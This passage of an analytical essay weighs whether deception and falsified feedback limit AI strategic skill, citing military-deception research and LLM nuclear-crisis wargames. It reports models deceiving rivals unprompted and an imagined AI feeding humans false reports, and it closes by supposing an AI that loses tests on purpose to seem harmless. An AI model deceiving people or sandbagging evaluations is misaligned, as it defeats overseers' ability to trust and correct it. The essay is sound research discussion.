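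They argue that if raw cognitive skill were the key to leading a large company, its chief executive should come from the top 0.1% of scores. This is weak evidence. The table doesn't show whether smarter executives make better decisions, and executives of larger firms have higher scores, which suggests that cognitive skill does matter. Differences between humans may also be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range.

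A further problem is that Barak and Edelman are mostly writing about unpredictability rather than hostility. Chaos narrows the gap between a strong planner and a weak one because neither can forecast, for example, next month's weather. Deception can widen that gap if the strong planner is also the better liar.

An agent that replans also depends less on long forecasts. If it makes a new plan every week, it has to predict the coming week fairly well and the coming year only roughly. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest against what they call "three-dimensional chess", elaborate plans that somebody has to follow for years without knowing whether they are working. Much of the argument doesn't apply to an agent that keeps observing results and correcting its plan. Hostile feedback is a more serious obstacle for such an agent because it interferes with those observations.

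Current AI progress gives some support to the case for a limit. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and in the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

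Strategy is also open-ended, and in one respect it is harder to grade than research, because a war usually has a clear result but single moves within it often don't. For example, the Allies saw German troops stay in Norway and credited their own deception, but the troops might have stayed anyway. If AI learns fastest where a program can check each answer, it should learn strategy more slowly than mathematics or coding. But the research papers don't show that the gap is permanent, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

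### The case against a limit

An AI can practice without fighting real wars. Programs trained through self-play have beaten the best humans at games of bluff, though with fixed rules and accurate feedback. Developers could also build thousands of simulated conflicts with different rules, including some in which sensors fail or allies lie. None of these would have to match a real war. An AI that had encountered many kinds of falsification might learn to check its sources routinely.

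Practice of this kind can still leave gaps, as it did for KataGo, and an opponent who looks for them will sometimes find one.

Many copies of an AI could also pool their experience. Barak and Edelman describe the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between an AI that is superior because it runs fast and one that is superior because many parts work in parallel. If 10,000 copies each spend a day negotiating with a different supplier, they hold as many negotiations as a person who holds one every working day for 40 years. The suppliers don't coordinate, so no single opponent can falsify all the results.

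Learning from many copies run in parallel works well for negotiation, fraud and computer intrusion, where contests are small and frequent, but badly for wars, because nobody can fight 10,000 of them at once. Copies also share their weaknesses, so a lie that fools one will probably fool the others.

The AI may be the one deceiving its opponents. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a future AI that carries out tasks lasting up to weeks and is better than the most capable humans at working through a computer, including giving directions to people. Such a system could leave its human opponents with late and false information by writing convincing reports, keeping hundreds of invented stories consistent, and acting before anyone had checked them.

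Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation. It does little to help someone talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But deceivers rarely have to talk their targets out of something they want. When the Germans asked for reports of where their flying bombs had landed, the British sent them misleading ones.

How much hostile feedback matters also depends on who the AI has to beat. Suppose an AI would win 90% of its contests against human planners if they didn't deceive it, but only 70% if they did. Deception would limit the AI, but the humans would still lose most of the time. Evidence that AI strategists will make mistakes doesn't show that they'll make more than people do.

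Barak and Edelman answer this question well by comparing an AI that pursues long-term goals with humans who have AI assistants for shorter tasks, such as securing computers and detecting misinformation. These assistants would close some of the gap between the humans and the AI, perhaps most of it. A reader of their essay objected that the AI needs to be much better than humans at only one kind of long-range plan. That is logically right, but the AI would also have to find that plan and carry it out before anyone responded.

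### Will AI help those who hide or those who search?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI will help people who hide military forces more than those who look for them. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) starts from a difference in the data each side has. The hider can measure his own tanks and missile launchers as often as he likes, so he can train a program to imitate how they look to a camera or radar. The searcher has to train his program on whatever data he can collect, which is noisy and incomplete and may include fakes.

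Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison. An adversary can keep these scarce by mixing false signals into its real radio traffic. Geist and Blumenthal imagine automated planners, which they call "fog of war machines", that would arrange decoys, signals and real equipment. These machines could produce ambiguity deception on a large scale, making the enemy's sensor data too confusing for software or analysts to interpret.

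Geist extended the argument to nuclear forces in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's 2025 review, explains the book's two reasons for doubting that more sensors will solve the problem. One is that a searcher with unreliable data needs a theory of which reports to discount, and can't get it from the data alone because any data about reliability may be unreliable too.

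Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on that theory. Suppose a country has 50 real missile launchers and 450 decoys, and a sensor recognizes a real launcher 95% of the time. The searcher thinks each decoy has a 5% chance of fooling the sensor, with a fresh chance at every look. In fact, half the decoys are good enough to fool it every time, and the other half never do. He picks one object and looks at it repeatedly:

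| Looks, all reporting "launcher" | Searcher's estimate that it is real | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 98% | 17% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 16% |

The searcher calculates correctly from a false assumption, so each extra look makes him more confident but no more accurate. He may have got the 5% figure from decoys he had already exposed, which were the poor ones. An independent channel, such as another kind of sensor that the decoys can't fool, would help him much more than further looks.

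The other reason is the amount of computing required. Suppose 20 similar trucks appear in each of several satellite images, and the searcher wants to track each truck from one image to the next. With two images, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair up the trucks. A good algorithm can find the best pairing without trying them all, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for three or more images. More images rule out some possibilities but also make the calculation larger.

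Lin qualifies these results in two ways. They concern the worst cases, and a commander may meet only easier ones. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and it often takes far less computation. The first qualification is weaker against an opponent who can choose the case, for instance by making his trucks cross paths between images. Still, the opponent has to work out which arrangements are hard and move real trucks to create them.

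Several analysts expect the searchers to win instead. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who worries that sensors everywhere and analysis of their data will together let adversaries reliably detect even mobile missiles and submarines. He also quotes Paul Bracken, who expects a large gain from combining many kinds of sensor, and James Johnson, who thinks AI could make the hunt for mobile nuclear weapons faster and cheaper.

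Horowitz describes how this might happen. Drones could watch missile launchers continuously, and fixed sensors in the narrow seas between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could warn of passing submarines. Software would combine the reports almost immediately. Continuous watching would work well against decoys, because a searcher who follows a launcher out of its garage doesn't have to recognize it later.

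A searcher who finds a launcher may still fail to hit it. Horowitz notes that the launcher can move while the searcher passes on its position and launches a weapon. If this takes 30 minutes and the launcher drives at 40 km/h, it could be up to 20 km away. The searcher then has the bombardier's problem, unless he can correct the weapon's course during its flight. At sea, he would need a very large number of sensors, and small underwater vehicles have little power and communicate poorly.

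A country that wants to disarm a nuclear enemy also has to find almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only about an 8% chance of destroying all 50. In an ordinary battle, destroying 95% of the enemy's launchers would be a great success. Geist's case is therefore stronger for nuclear deterrence than for war in general.

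Horowitz thinks that optimists and pessimists about AI in nuclear forces may both be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, once it works well. Leaders' beliefs can matter as much as the facts. A government that wrongly thinks its missiles are easy to find may automate its response or feel pressure to strike first. Geist and Blumenthal also expect more anxiety, because neither side could be sure what the other was hiding.

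If Geist is right, an AI would struggle to find enemy forces among good decoys, but it would be unusually good at hiding things itself because the hider has the advantage. His argument therefore gives no general reason to expect AI to be weak at strategy.

### What wargames with language models have tested

Earlier wargames with language models mainly measured how readily the models escalated a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which models controlled eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing among 27 actions. Every model tended to escalate. Two studies from 2026 also show how models deal with hidden information and dishonest opponents.

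In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a two-player strategy game. Each side mines uranium, builds units and tries to destroy the enemy's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. A player sees only what is near its own forces and never learns how much uranium the other side has. The players can also send each other messages, which may be false.

The game rejected 5.6% of the models' actions as illegal. About 58% of those came from false beliefs about the hidden board, such as an order to a unit that no longer existed or an attack on an enemy that had moved. Models with fewer illegal actions won slightly more often, but with only 15 models this could easily be chance. Models that thought for longer did not clearly win more often.

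The models distrusted almost every offer, accepting only 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace proposals. Before the one peace agreement, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, but according to Ricci it had 24. GLM 5.2, which had 11, couldn't check the claim and accepted a draw. That was probably the right choice, since DeepSeek would soon have had the missing unit. The case shows that a small lie can work when the rest of the story is true, but a single case can't show how well the models detect lies.

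In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Nobody told the models to deceive, but they often did. Gemini's announcements matched its actions only half the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time when little was at stake, but at nuclear levels it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced.

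Some scenarios had a deadline and others didn't, and the results changed sharply between them:

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in the games without a deadline that its opponents could safely push it back. With a deadline, it sometimes stayed restrained until the last moment and then attacked. In one game it announced serious escalation on turn 18 but did very little. On turn 19 it chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had expected a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through.

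Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 turning its reputation into a weapon, which may give the model too much credit. By Payne's figures, the model announced the nuclear campaign on turn 19 and then chose it, so its last announcement was honest. The restraint may have been a plan, or the model may have behaved differently once it was about to lose. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

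Either way, Gemini's mistake supports the argument for a limit. It had seen its opponent's past actions accurately and without delay, but they misled it because the opponent changed its behavior. In another game, Gemini wrote that its rival's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but then forecast only a threat. It had recognized the problem but didn't act on it, like the Qwen models that noticed false calculations and still reported them.

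The same study also supports the other side. The models deceived one another without being told to and judged their opponents' characters fairly accurately. They had apparently learned these skills in their general training, as Soares would predict.

Neither study settles how far falsified feedback limits an AI's skill at strategy. A player could lie in its messages, but it couldn't make a failed attack look like a success. The models also had little chance to learn. In Ricci's game they started each match with no memory of earlier ones, and Payne's models played each rival only six times. Neither study included human players, so the results don't show whether people would be harder or easier to fool.

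### What would change each side's mind

The two sides could agree that AI will keep improving at tasks where answers are easy to check. They disagree about how much of strategy an AI can learn from those tasks, and how much it can learn only from the opponent it is facing.

Researchers could test this with an unfamiliar strategy game in which an opponent can fake a fixed share of the results. A strong model and a weaker one would play the same opponents, first with honest results, then with a tenth of them faked, then with half. If the strong model kept its lead throughout, general skill would seem to carry over to hostile settings, and people who expect a limit should become much less confident. If the lead shrank toward zero, believers in convergence would have to make an exception for strategy.

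In 2022, Barak and Edelman called for a related experiment on how noise and unpredictability during training affect models of different complexity. A good version would compare random noise with an opponent who makes the same number of changes but chooses where to make them. If large models lost their advantage only against the opponent, hostility would be a much bigger obstacle than noise.

A longer version of Payne's game would test whether AI can learn from betrayal. A model could play hundreds of games against opponents who build a reputation and then act against it at unpredictable times. It would be evidence for convergence if the model's forecasts also improved against new opponents who misled it in new ways, since improvement against the same opponents would show only that it had learned their habits. People with AI assistants should play the same games, because they are the competitors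 that matter in Barak and Edelman's argument.

To test Geist's claim, armies could hold exercises with real vehicles and decoys and give both sides AI. One success for the searchers would prove little, because the hiders would need time to study what had given them away. If the searchers still found nearly everything after several rounds of better decoys, Geist's claim would be hard to defend. Armies have good reason to keep such results secret, so the public debate may continue long after an army knows the answer.

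Kapoor and colleagues have already begun to test their view, and they plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations as models improve. If reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, the case for a limit would lose one of its two arguments. The argument from hostile feedback would remain, because reviewers don't try to mislead the agents about whether their experiments worked.

All these experiments are less reliable if the AI knows it is being tested. A system that expected to gain by appearing harmless could lose on purpose, giving the researchers false feedback. A strong performance would therefore be better evidence of the AI's skill than a weak one would be of its limits.
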